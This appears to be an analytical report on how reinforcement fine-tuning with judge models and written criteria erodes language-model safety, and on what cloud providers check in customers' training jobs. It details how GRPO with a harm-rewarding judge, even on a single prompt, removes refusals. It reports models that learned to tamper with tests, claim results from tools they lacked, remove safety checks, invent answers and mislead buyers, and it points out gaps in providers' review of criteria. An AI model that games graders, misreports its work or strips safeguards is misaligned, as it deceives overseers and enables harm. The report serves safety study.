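Answers with higher rewards gain probability, and a smaller β makes the gain larger. The change in the share of safe answers is then

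covariance of safety and exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ average of exp(reward ÷ β)

where covariance measures whether two things go up and down together. If safety and reward are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the share of safe answers stays the same. That is plausible for mathematics, because a request for help with a burglary has no correct numerical answer and earns nothing however the model responds.

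However, the proof assumes that training can change the answers to one prompt without affecting the others, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all prompts. Training on arithmetic could still affect answers about burglary, and only experiments can show whether it does.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) found a spillover of this kind in models trained by reinforcement learning to use a search tool. The trained models mostly refused plain harmful requests, as their starting models did. But once something triggered a search, they ran a series of harmful searches and scored worse on safety than the starting models. A test of only plain harmful questions would have missed most of this. Training with GRPO did more damage than the older method, proximal policy optimization.

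The type of algorithm offers no protection by itself. In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward that favoured harmful answers and quickly reversed the safety behaviour of five models.

### How a written criterion breaks the assumption

A judge model applying a written criterion scores every response it is given, including refusals, and doesn't automatically give zero to responses outside mathematics. Many reasonable criteria make a refusal look like a bad answer.

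Suppose the shop from earlier replaces "polite and brief" with "the customer should get what they asked for". Someone then asks for a neighbour's delivery details. The untrained model refuses 90% of the time and hands over the details the other 10%. The judge scores refusals 0.2 and compliant answers 0.8. With β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of refusing by exp(2), about 7.4, and the probability of complying by exp(8), about 2,981. Once the two results are rescaled to add up to one, the trained model complies 98% of the time. Under "polite and brief", the judge might have scored both kinds of answer 0.8, and the split would have stayed at 90 to 10.

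Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage when independence fails. The limit grows with the distance between the trained model and the original. In this example it is about 2.9, which is too high to be useful because a share can't change by more than 1.

Real training would usually stop short of that extreme. GRPO also learns only from answers that the model produces. If a model complies 10% of the time, a group of four answers has about a 34% chance of containing at least one compliant answer. If it complies once in a thousand times, the chance is 0.4%, and the criterion will rarely have a compliant answer to reward. Refusals are therefore easy to train away when the model sometimes complies, and somewhat harder when it almost never does. The prompts also matter. If a shop trains only on questions about late parcels, the judge will see few refusals to mark down, but the model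 might still learn to give in to ordinary complaints and then do the same with more harmful requests.

Detailed rubrics may carry the same bias. Mahmoud and colleagues examined rubrics that mostly rewarded answers for what they contained. A refusal contains almost none of the listed items, so it would score near the bottom unless the rubric also rewarded refusing where appropriate.

No published experiment has measured how GRPO training on each of a range of ordinary business criteria changes a model's refusals. The closest evidence comes from training models with graders that reward bad work in one field and from training models for commercial success.

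### Graders that reward bad work

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security holes and found that it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour learned in narrow training spreads to unrelated situations. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the model saw thousands of complete examples of insecure code. Wang and colleagues asked whether training a model with only a score, and no examples, could have the same effect.

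The researchers trained o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and a "helpful-only" version of it that OpenAI had trained without safety data. The training tasks involved writing code and giving advice on health, law and car maintenance. A judge model assigned rewards according to written instructions, which favoured insecure code or inaccurate advice in one set of runs and accurate answers in the control runs. The researchers then asked the models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

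Rewarding bad work produced significant misalignment in many of the fields, and it increased as training went on. The helpful-only models became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained ones. Longer training also made the models less coherent, so the researchers used the last saved version of each model that gave incoherent answers less than 5% of the time. Models rewarded for wrong advice referred to characters other than ChatGPT in their written reasoning, including "AntiGPT" and a "bad boy persona", and did so on far more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice.

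To explain this, Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o models that they had fine-tuned on bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down made misaligned versions behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text. On their account, playing a villain is an easy way to produce bad car advice, but the model then plays the villain on other questions too. One model trained on such advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

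*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) gives a simpler explanation: fine-tuning undoes earlier alignment training and returns the model to its raw state. Giordani compared a raw 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with its instruction-trained version and a version misaligned by fine-tuning on insecure code. The raw and misaligned versions gave similar probabilities to harmful answers, while the instruction-trained version gave them much lower ones.

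Erosion of safety training can't be the whole explanation for OpenAI's results. The helpful-only models had little safety training to lose, and they still became broadly misaligned. In the reinforcement learning experiments, they became even more misaligned than the safety-trained models. Giordani's analysis also suggests that erosion isn't the only cause. Training on insecure code changed the weights in a different and sometimes opposite direction when the user had asked for the code for teaching purposes, although the code was identical. Betley and colleagues had found that the teaching version caused no broad misalignment. What the model learns seems to depend on what kind of assistant would give that answer to that request.

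A reviewer would probably catch a criterion that asked for dangerous advice on brakes. The same paper's reward-hacking experiment is closer to what might happen to a well-meaning customer. A model in the o3-mini family learned to solve programming tasks under a grader that didn't detect tampering with the tests. By the end it cheated about 80% of the time, whereas a copy trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader hardly cheated. Both scored zero for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. The goal of writing working programs was harmless, and the customer's only mistake would have been using a careless grader.

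Graders can go wrong in the same way. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied reward models, which developers train to score answers and often reuse across projects. Training them on narrow harmful data reversed their preferences in other fields too, while harmless data in a control run didn't. They were also easier to corrupt than language models, reaching 88% to 98% on the paper's measure of reversal, while a language model given the same data reached at most 71%. Their general abilities hardly suffered, so a customer who reused a corrupted grader might not notice anything wrong.

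### Sales, votes and engagement

A criterion can reward harmful conduct even if the grader does exactly what the customer asked. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience when selling electronics using Amazon product descriptions, campaigning for office using real candidates' biographies, and writing social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each read two competing messages and picked the one they preferred.

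El and Zou used two training methods, neither of which was GRPO. In the simpler one, the model wrote competing messages and learned to imitate the winner. In the other, it also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Both methods still resemble reinforcement fine-tuning, because an outside judgment determines which of the model's own answers to reinforce. The training used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and the tests used another 1,024. GPT-4o checked the messages against the source material for false or harmful content, and human reviewers validated its checks.

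The table gives the results of the method that included the audience's thoughts. The gains are in percentage points above 50%, the share of contests that an unchanged model would win.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in sales contests | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Gain in election contests | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
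| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Gain in social media contests | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates of bad content went up, but the rate of disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell by more than a quarter. The invented details were often small. One sales pitch mentioned a watch case's "silicone material", which wasn't in the product description, and one post about a bombing gave the number of dead as 80 instead of 78.

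The paper's summary makes the effect sound bigger than it is. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% for Qwen. It also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the rise from Qwen. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by about four pitches in a thousand while its results barely improved, so competition may not have caused the rise. El and Zou compare the trained models with untrained ones, so part of the rise could come from fine-tuning itself. Training on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of competition.

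The audience was also artificial, although human participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch too, choosing it in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. El and Zou didn't test the posts and campaign statements on people.

Even with these limits, the direction of the results makes sense. The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, never the product description, so the model lost no reward for adding a false detail that made a product more attractive. Training favoured whatever sold, so it could reward dishonesty. A user could express the same goal as "a good reply makes the reader want to buy", which contains no harmful words for a reviewer to find.

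Explicit instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent this in El and Zou's models, whose reward depended only on the audience's choice. A customer could instead write truthfulness into the criterion, but a judge model can enforce it only if it has the product description to compare with the pitch.

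## What happens when the criterion rewards harmful answers?

If a customer trains a model using a judge model that gives its highest scores to harmful answers, the trained model stops refusing most harmful requests but usually keeps most of its ability. This happens because reinforcement fine-tuning pushes a model towards whatever the reward favours and changes its other behaviour comparatively little. For the same reason, training with a reward for correct mathematics leaves most of the safety behaviour intact.

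The closest test is *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft. It used GRPO to train 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. A judge model gave higher scores to answers that carried out a harmful request than to refusals. The models had no harmful answers to imitate. They trained on a collection of harmful requests in one version of the experiment, and in the other on a single, fairly mild request that didn't ask for violence, illegal activity or explicit content.

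### How much safety behaviour one prompt removes

A model that answers every harmful request is of little use to anyone if the training has wrecked it. Russinovich and colleagues therefore multiply two numbers:

overall score = attack success rate × retained ability

The attack success rate is an average over five sets of harmful requests. Retained ability compares the model's results on six ordinary tests with the original model's. A model that answers 90% of harmful requests and keeps 90% of its ability scores 81%.

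Training on many prompts scored 81% on average across the 15 models, and training on one prompt scored 79%. Two earlier methods, which edit the weights directly, scored lower. Abliteration, which finds a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and changes the weights so that the model stops producing it, scored 69%. TwinBreak, which finds and removes the parameters that seem to matter for safety, scored 58%.

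GRPO's lead over abliteration is partly due to broken models. The researchers downloaded abliterated models that other people had made, and some of them didn't work properly. The two larger Ministral models scored about 24% on MMLU, roughly what guessing would give, and under 2% on school mathematics. Without the four Ministral models, abliteration's published scores are about level with single-prompt training and only a few points behind training on many prompts. TwinBreak's average covers just ten models, two of which it ruined. So GRPO's advantage seems to be mainly reliability. It is more surprising that cutting the training set to a single request only lowered the score from 81% to 79%.

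The results for GPT-OSS-20B show both what the training achieved and what the averages hide.

| Test | Original | Many prompts | One prompt | Abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry-Bench (harmful requests) | 13.2% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 70.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.2% | 86.2% | 93.7% | 97.7% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 0.2% | 60.8% | 45.7% | 18.3% |
| School mathematics | 79.1% | 83.3% | 82.5% | 78.5% |
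| Following instructions | 68.8% | 67.1% | 56.2% | 66.0% |

Sorry-Bench sorts its requests into 44 categories. After training on one prompt, the model answered at least 60% of the requests in every category, including malware, terrorism and libel, none of which the prompt had mentioned. Some categories, such as medical and legal advice, are much milder, so the overall 93% includes answers that few people would call dangerous. StrongREJECT scores each answer from 0 to 1 instead of passing or failing it, and on that test the same model reached only 45.7%.

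The average for retained ability can also hide losses on individual tests. GPT-OSS-20B lost almost a fifth of its instruction-following score after single-prompt training, but gains on other tests cancelled the loss, so its average was about 100%. The same score fell further in a DeepSeek model based on Llama, from 58.6% to 25.0%, while training on many prompts lowered it by only four points. In 11 of the 15 models, instruction-following was worse after training on one prompt than on many. A single prompt removes refusals about as well as a whole dataset does, but it tends to damage the model more.

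### Why one prompt spreads to other kinds of harm

Training might have changed how harmful the model judges requests to be. To test this, Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate 100 Sorry-Bench requests from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful), before and after training on the single prompt. The average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96. The model rated 93% of the requests lower than before and only 3% higher. Ratings fell across the categories, which would also make the model less likely to refuse requests of every kind.

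That can't be the whole explanation, because 5.96 is well above the middle of the scale, and the trained model still rated most of these requests as harmful. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, found even less change in two other models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which they also trained with a judge that rewarded harmful answers. When asked whether a request broke safety policy and whether a safe assistant should refuse it, the trained models answered much as the originals had. But they complied when given the same sort of request directly.

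The models regained some caution when Kabir and Tiganj told them to reflect on safety before answering. The average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for Qwen and from 5.0 to 2.7 for Llama. The two studies used different models and questions, which may be why one found a clear shift in judgement and the other hardly any. Both results are consistent with Guo, Chen and colleagues' finding that, after harmless fine-tuning, a model can stop refusing harmful requests but still recognise them as harmful.

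In Microsoft's second experiment, Russinovich and colleagues looked for the refusal mechanism in Gemma 2 9B. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, and earlier research had found a few directions in the space of these numbers that separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Removing these directions makes a model stop refusing. The researchers located four such directions in the original model and four in the version trained on one prompt, then removed each set in turn while the model responded to 42 harmful requests.

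Removing the original model's directions cut refusals from 100% to 28.6%. Removing the trained model's directions cut them only to 61.9%, and the average angle between the two sets was 29 degrees. The training seems to have partly shifted a shared refusal mechanism without deleting it. However, the test was small, and the researchers report no comparison with randomly chosen directions, so it is hard to know how much of the fall to 61.9% would also have come from removing random directions.

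If one mechanism handles all refusals, training against it on one kind of request should weaken it for the others. Kabir and Tiganj saw this when they trained models on just eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violence. Averaged over 16 categories, the models' answers scored about 4.6 out of 5 for harm, and answers in the trained category were only slightly more harmful than the rest. The main exception was training on privacy requests, which had less effect on other categories.

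Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft applied the same approach to a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using only prompts for sexual images. The share of harmful images in that category rose from 56% to nearly 90%, but the increases in violent and disturbing images were smaller and less consistent. The researchers suggest that the effect spread less than in language models because a language model can already produce most kinds of harmful text but refuses to, whereas an image model may never have learned to draw some of the content.

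### Rewards compared with harmful examples

Three teams compared rewarding a model's own harmful answers with supervised fine-tuning on harmful answers from elsewhere. In all three, the reward-trained models ended up at least as harmful as the fine-tuned ones, and in most cases they kept more of their ability.

In the HarmRLVR study, Liu and colleagues reversed the safety behaviour of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the same 64 harmful requests for supervised training and reward training. The average attack success rate rose from about 9% in the original models to about 85% after supervised training and 96% after reward training. They counted an answer as a success only if it got the top harm score of 5, and the average scores were much closer, at 4.8 and 4.9. The supervised models often kept a disclaimer in their answers, so part of the 11-point gap in success rates may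 reflect tone more than content.

The effect on ability in that study depended on the model. Two Llama models lost 12 and 14 points of accuracy on classification and mathematics tests after supervised training. After reward training, one gained about 3 points and the other lost about 6. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models, accuracy after the two methods differed by no more than a point.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, made a fairer comparison, since they gave both methods about the same computing resources and ran the supervised training at three strengths. Their paper is mainly about a defence, but it begins by measuring the threat on two Qwen models and a Ministral model. For Qwen2.5 7B they found:

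| Training | Harmful answers on StrongREJECT | School mathematics | Malicious specialist questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 89.4% | 15.0% |
| Supervised, gentle | 30.0% | 87.6% | 30.4% |
| Supervised, stronger | 65.5% | 33.2% | 52.1% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68.1% | 49.4% | 11.8% |
| Reward | 78.6% | 89.2% | 65.3% |

Gentle supervised training left the model capable, but it still refused much of the time. Stronger supervised training removed more refusals but ruined the model's arithmetic. Reward training removed more refusals than either, and the model lost almost no ability. The trade-off was milder for Ministral 8B. Gentle supervised training took that model to 69% on StrongREJECT without hurting its mathematics, while reward training took it to 84%.

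Liu and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each method moved a model's probabilities on ordinary tasks. Supervised training moved them by 0.13 and reward training by 0.02, which fits the idea that learning from its own answers disturbs a model less. The safety behaviour changed almost completely, while nearly everything else stayed the same.

Kabir and Tiganj report the largest difference. Their supervised Llama model fell from 76.9% to 2.4% on school mathematics, while the reward-trained one scored 77.5%. They caution that the training wasn't fully matched. The supervised models became harmful more slowly, so the researchers trained them for longer, which may have caused some of the damage. The reward-trained Llama model still lost 10 points on a test of truthfulness and 15 on a test of social bias, while the reward-trained Qwen model lost only about 3 points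 and 1 point.

Kabir and Tiganj also claim that asking a model to reflect on safety helps much more after reward training than after supervised training. Their results support this for Qwen but not for Llama. Reflection lowered the supervised Llama model's harm score from 4.9 to 2.5, about as much as it lowered the reward-trained model's score.

Restoring safety behaviour may be harder than removing it. Liu and colleagues reversed their reward so that refusals scored high, then trained on the same 64 requests. This worked on a DeepSeek model that had never had dedicated safety training, cutting its attack success rate from 29% to 0.4%. On a Llama 3 model that they had just made harmful, the rate fell only from 96.9% to 96.5%, and accuracy on ordinary tests dropped from 81% to 53%.

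They take this as evidence of a basic asymmetry between breaking safety behaviour and repairing it. A simpler reason may be that a model that almost never refuses gives GRPO no refusals to reinforce. Supervised training on written refusals wouldn't have that problem, but the experiment didn't include it.

### Willing is not the same as able

Most of these figures measure how willing a model is to help with harmful requests. A model with a high attack success rate may still give wrong instructions. Models also did nearly all the scoring. Liu and colleagues checked their judge against human reviewers and found strong agreement, which suggests that the judge can recognise harmful types of answer. But a reviewer without specialist knowledge can recognise a recipe for a nerve agent without being able to tell whether it would work.

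Removing the refusals gives the user access to whatever the model learned before its safety training, including the mistakes. The last column of the Qwen table shows that a model can refuse less often and also become less accurate. Feng and colleagues built that test by rewording questions about dangerous specialist knowledge as openly malicious requests, so a model scores only if it complies and answers correctly. The original model scored 15%, largely because it refused. The most strongly supervised model complied far more often but scored 11.8%, because the training had destroyed so much of its knowledge.

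The test alone can't establish that the reward-trained model's 65.3% is a gain in harmful capability, although Feng and colleagues describe it as one. The original model refused questions it could have answered, and its score doesn't show how many, so the rise may come entirely from knowledge the model already had.

Kabir and Tiganj separated the two more directly by checking whether harmful answers were also valid. Their reward-trained Qwen model complied with 74% of the requests and gave a valid harmful answer to 56%. For Llama, the figures were 81% and 66%. So roughly one in five compliant answers failed the check.

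Their reward also taught the models to make things up. When asked about things that don't exist, the original Llama model invented an answer 16% of the time, and the reward-trained one did so 97% of the time. For Qwen, the rate rose from 61% to 99%. The trained models also claimed to have carried out actions for which they had no tools. This is another example of reward hacking, because the judge rewarded compliance and the models learned to go along with every request, including those they couldn't fulfill.

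The share of wrong answers varies greatly between models. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) edited the weights of several open-weight models to remove refusals, then asked the models for chemical and biological procedures. He used GPT-4.1 to check the answers for fatal flaws, meaning mistakes that would make a procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. GPT-4.1 found a fatal flaw in 45% of the answers from GPT-OSS-20B, the model that reached 93% on Sorry-Bench after training on a single prompt, and in about 2% of those from Gemma 4 31B, a newer and larger model.

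Both figures are probably too low for dangerous requests in general, because Russinovich had first screened out requests that drew poor answers. An answer with no detected flaw also hasn't been shown to work. Still, the difference between the two models is large. Someone who removes the refusals from a weak model gets many confident, unmarked errors, but with a stronger model they get mostly sound answers, so refusals matter more as open-weight models improve.

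This kind of reward training doesn't correct factual errors, because the judge scores how fully an answer complies and doesn't check the facts. Russinovich demonstrated this on a Qwen model that had been deliberately trained to give false instructions if its refusals were removed. After GRP-Obliteration, more than half of the model's answers contained a fatal flaw, but it still earned a reward of 0.85 out of 1, so a customer watching only the reward would have thought the training had fully succeeded.

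### Larger models and hosted services

The largest model in any of these reward-training experiments had about 20 billion parameters, while the biggest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Larger models may be more resistant to this kind of training. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen model on a mixture of ordinary tasks and harmful requests. After training, the average harm score out of 100 was 37 for the 2-billion-parameter model, 14 for the 4-billion one and 11 for the 8-billion one. But that range of sizes is narrow, and the pattern didn't continue in Microsoft's results, where GPT-OSS-20B lost its refusals as readily as many of the smaller models.

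A bigger limitation for anyone applying these findings to a commercial service is that the researchers had access to the weights. Microsoft's team, Liu and colleagues, Feng and colleagues, and Kabir and Tiganj all ran the training themselves, so no provider screened the prompts, read the criterion or tested the finished model.

Huang and colleagues have since shown that training a model with rewards for harmful answers can succeed on a hosted service. They used Tinker to raise GPT-OSS-20B's average harm score from under 6 to between 53 and 79 on three sets of requests, and estimated that such an attack could cost as little as $20. Tinker did not require them to send the criterion to the provider. None of these experiments submitted a harmful criterion to a service such as Amazon Bedrock, where the provider could read it.

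In its public account of the study, Microsoft says that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful answers in many real deployments. It advises teams to run safety tests alongside the usual ability tests whenever they adapt a model. Ability tests alone are not enough, because in the Qwen table the model that gave harmful answers to 79% of StrongREJECT's requests scored within a quarter of a point of the original on school mathematics.

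## What do providers check before they release a customer's model?

OpenAI and Microsoft document two main checks on a customer's fine-tuned model: screening the data before training and testing the model's answers afterwards. Amazon, Google and Thinking Machines Lab publish less about checks on training and more about watching for abuse once a model is in use. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab all let customers train against a written criterion, but none of their guides to these services mentions a review of the criterion itself.

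### Opening an account

Before OpenAI stopped admitting new customers, it verified organizations that wanted reinforcement fine-tuning by having someone on the account upload pictures of an identity document and their own face. Microsoft chooses which customers may train GPT-5 but left o4-mini open to all of them.

AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* explains how a customer authorizes Bedrock to read the customer's stored files and run its scoring program. These permissions protect the customer's data but don't vet the customer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use*, revised in January 2026, requires customers to give accurate account details and confirm that they aren't under sanctions.

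An identity check gives the provider someone to hold responsible and makes it harder for a banned customer to return under another name. But it doesn't show what a particular training job is for.

### Screening the files

OpenAI automatically screens the training file (up to 50,000 examples) and the test file (up to 1,000) when the customer starts a job, not when they upload the files. Once a file has passed, the customer can reuse it without delay. OpenAI doesn't say whether it screens the file again if the customer uses it with a new grader.

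Microsoft screens both files for o4-mini in the same way. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* lists four kinds of harmful content that Microsoft looks for in training data: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the data contains such content above a set severity, the job fails, the customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm, and Microsoft doesn't charge for it. That page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, so the categories for o4-mini may differ.

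Amazon screens at least some fine-tuning jobs. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* lists an error that appears when automated tests find material that may conflict with Anthropic's licence terms. Customers can then remove anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policies or contact support. AWS's overview of reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, which doesn't include Claude, mentions no comparable test.

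Screening works best on files that contain answers, because the answers show what the customer wants the model to do. Suppose the shop's file includes a shopper asking for a neighbour's delivery details. A supervised file would also include the reply, either a polite refusal or the neighbour's address. A reinforcement file may not include a reply. The shop could then use the same file to train the model to refuse or to hand over the address, changing only the criterion.

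This gap is part of Microsoft's file format. According to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) with Azure OpenAI o4-mini (Preview)*, the last message in each training conversation must come from the user, whereas in a supervised file it comes from the assistant. Amazon presents the missing answers as a convenience, telling customers in *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) that they won't need labelled datasets.

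The screener sometimes still has answers to check, because reinforcement files can include reference answers in separate fields. The sample file in OpenAI's guide has one for every question, so the judge model can compare the trained model's answer with it. But OpenAI requires these fields only if the grader uses them, and a judge model can grade answers on a goal like "polite and brief" without them.

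OpenAI's rejection message, which customers have quoted on its forum, gives two possible reasons: the file contains too many examples that break OpenAI's policies, or it would train the model to produce outputs that break them. The second is hard to judge from prompts alone. Rejecting every file of disturbing prompts would also turn away companies that want to train a model to refuse them. A dangerous file may also look harmless. In Microsoft's GRP-Obliteration experiments, training on a single fairly mild request was enough to weaken a model's safeguards, though no provider screened that request.

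### The criterion and the practice answers

The customer sends OpenAI the judge model's instructions, which contain the criterion, in the same request that starts the training. The safety checks described in OpenAI's guide cover the files and the resulting model. The guide doesn't mention any human or automated review of the instructions.

Microsoft tells customers that the grader determines what the model optimizes for. It also offers a tool that checks a grader before training, but the tool only confirms that the configuration is valid. A criterion that rewarded insults could presumably pass if the customer filled in the fields correctly.

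Amazon's Bedrock console converts the judge model's instructions into a small scoring program. According to AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, a customer's own scoring program can also call outside services. The customer can then keep the criterion off Amazon's servers, as customers can keep it off the provider's servers with Microsoft's outside grader and Tinker.

Any of these companies may be reviewing criteria without saying so. Providers have a reason to keep quiet about their filters, because a detailed description would help people get around them. But customers and regulators can't rely on a check that nobody has described.

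A provider that never sees the text of a harmful criterion could still detect it from the answers the model gives during training. If the highest-scoring answers are the ones that give away customers' addresses, the purpose of the training is fairly clear. OpenAI already stores the records it would need for this check. At each validation step, it saves the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's output together so that customers can see where the model is weak or the grader is too harsh. OpenAI doesn't say whether it examines these records itself.

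Thinking Machines' servers also produce the practice answers. Under the company's terms, these answers are customer content, which it has the right "but not the obligation" to review, automatically or by hand.

### Testing the finished model

After training, OpenAI tests the model in 13 categories, which fall into a few broad groups:

| Subject | OpenAI's categories |
|---|---|
| Hate and harassment | hate; hate/threatening; harassment/threatening |
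| Sexual content | sexual; sexual/minors |
| Self-harm | self-harm/intent; self-harm/instructions |
| Violence and crime | violence; illicit (advice on committing illicit acts) |
| Content that OpenAI's policies define | advice; propaganda; sensitive; highly-sensitive |

Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's test answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the customer from deploying the model and says which categories failed. The customer can then change the training and try again. The guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test questions, so an outsider can't work out how much worse a model could become and still pass.

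Checking the trained model before release suits reinforcement fine-tuning better than file screening does, because it tests what the model has learned and doesn't depend on example answers or on reading the criterion. A model that answers nearly every harmful request, as the ones in the GRP-Obliteration experiments did, should do badly on any reasonable version of this check.

These checks may miss subtler damage. El and Zou's sales models invented product details, and none of the 13 categories is about dishonesty, though the vague "advice" category might cover some cases. The o3-mini model that learned to cheat on programming tasks might also pass, since it gave no misaligned answers to the general questions OpenAI's researchers asked. OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests for their particular use.

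Customers can pause a job and use the model as it stands, but OpenAI first puts the paused model through its normal safety screening, so pausing isn't a way to avoid the final test. OpenAI also keeps the three earlier versions from each job with the highest validation scores, and customers can use those too. The guide doesn't specify whether OpenAI tests each of them separately.

Microsoft tests a finished model by simulating conversations with it and measuring how often it produces the same four kinds of harmful content. If the rate is too high for any kind, the customer can't deploy the model and doesn't pay for the training. Customers can't adjust the thresholds, even if they have customized their content filters elsewhere. Microsoft stores only whether the model is deployable.

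Qi, Zeng and colleagues saw safety worsen most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, none of which fits easily under Microsoft's four categories. OpenAI's "illicit" category should cover at least malware and fraud. As with the data check, Microsoft's description covers only the GPT-4 family. Its guide for o4-mini says that pausing a job creates a deployable version of the model, but doesn't mention a safety test for that version.

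AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* explains how to train a model and lists warning signs such as falling validation scores, but it describes no safety test of the trained model. Customers can now train three models this way on Bedrock: Nova 2 Lite, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-20B. In Microsoft's experiments, GPT-OSS-20B readily stopped refusing harmful requests.

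Thinking Machines Lab focuses its testing on the base model. Before releasing its own Inkling models, the company fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests and tested what they could do. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that these versions were no more capable at tasks involving weapons of mass destruction or hacking than existing open-weight models. The company reasons that someone will eventually remove the refusals, so it should find out in advance how much harm that would allow. This is sensible for a model that anyone can download, but the test can't identify customers who remove refusals, and it doesn't cover the other companies' models on Tinker.

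### Watching the model in use

Amazon's most detailed rules apply to models that Bedrock customers can't train against a criterion. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exceptions for some customers. Its staff may review any of this traffic that an automated classifier flags. For OpenAI's closed models, Amazon keeps only flagged traffic. None of the three models in Bedrock's reinforcement service falls under these rules, and AWS exempts GPT-OSS-20B by name. Amazon's general automated detection may still cover all three. If it finds a possible violation, Amazon can email the customer to ask for an explanation and can suspend access if it gets no reply.

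Amazon also monitors some customized models on SageMaker. For models from Nova Forge, its programme for building on Nova, AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that check content for harm without giving people access to users' prompts or the model's answers.

Google also runs automated classifiers on its AI services. If they detect suspicious activity, Google Cloud may log the customer's prompts for up to 30 days to investigate. Gemini has separate protections against child sexual abuse material and copyrighted text, and customers can set filters for other harmful content. Google Cloud warns that motivated attackers may still get past its default protections.

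Providers can monitor a model this way only while it stays on their servers. Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning is safer than publishing weights because the provider can monitor use, keep guardrails in place and revoke access. But for many models on Tinker, customers can download the weights after training, which ends the monitoring. The extra risk is limited because the original weights were already public and the customer could have trained them elsewhere.

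The table brings the documented checks together. "No information" leaves open whether the provider has a check.

| What the provider inspects | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon Bedrock | Google | Thinking Machines (Tinker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | ID and face pictures for verified organizations | Chooses who may train GPT-5 | No information | No information | Requires accurate account details |
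| Prompts | Automated screening of both files | Automated screening of both files | Automated tests for Claude jobs; no information for reinforcement jobs | No information | May review them |
| Grader text | No information | No information beyond a validity check | No information | No information | Customer need not send it |
| Answers during training | Stores them for the customer; no information on its own review | No information | No information | No information | May review them |
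| Final model | 13 categories; blocks models that fail | Four kinds of harm, for the GPT-4 family; blocks models that fail | No information | No information | Tests its own base models; no information on customers' models |
| Later use | No information in the training guide | Content filters | Automated abuse detection; possible suspension | Automated classifiers; may log suspicious prompts | May review use on its servers |

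### When the checks stop legitimate work

Some customers say these checks have blocked harmless projects. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, an academic describes trying to train GPT-4o mini to classify political discourse. OpenAI rejected the training file, which included crude language and political argument, although it had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. Support staff suggested removing the offending examples, but then the new results could not have been compared with the old ones. The researcher then tried a public collection of Twitter posts that academics use for testing, and OpenAI rejected that too.

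Others in the thread first screened their files with OpenAI's Moderation API, a public tool for detecting harmful text. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the tool flagged, and the job still failed. Another got a file accepted even though the tool had flagged some of its examples, so OpenAI's check on training files evidently applied different standards from the tool. The rejection message didn't identify the offending lines, so some customers split their files and submitted each piece separately to see which ones failed.

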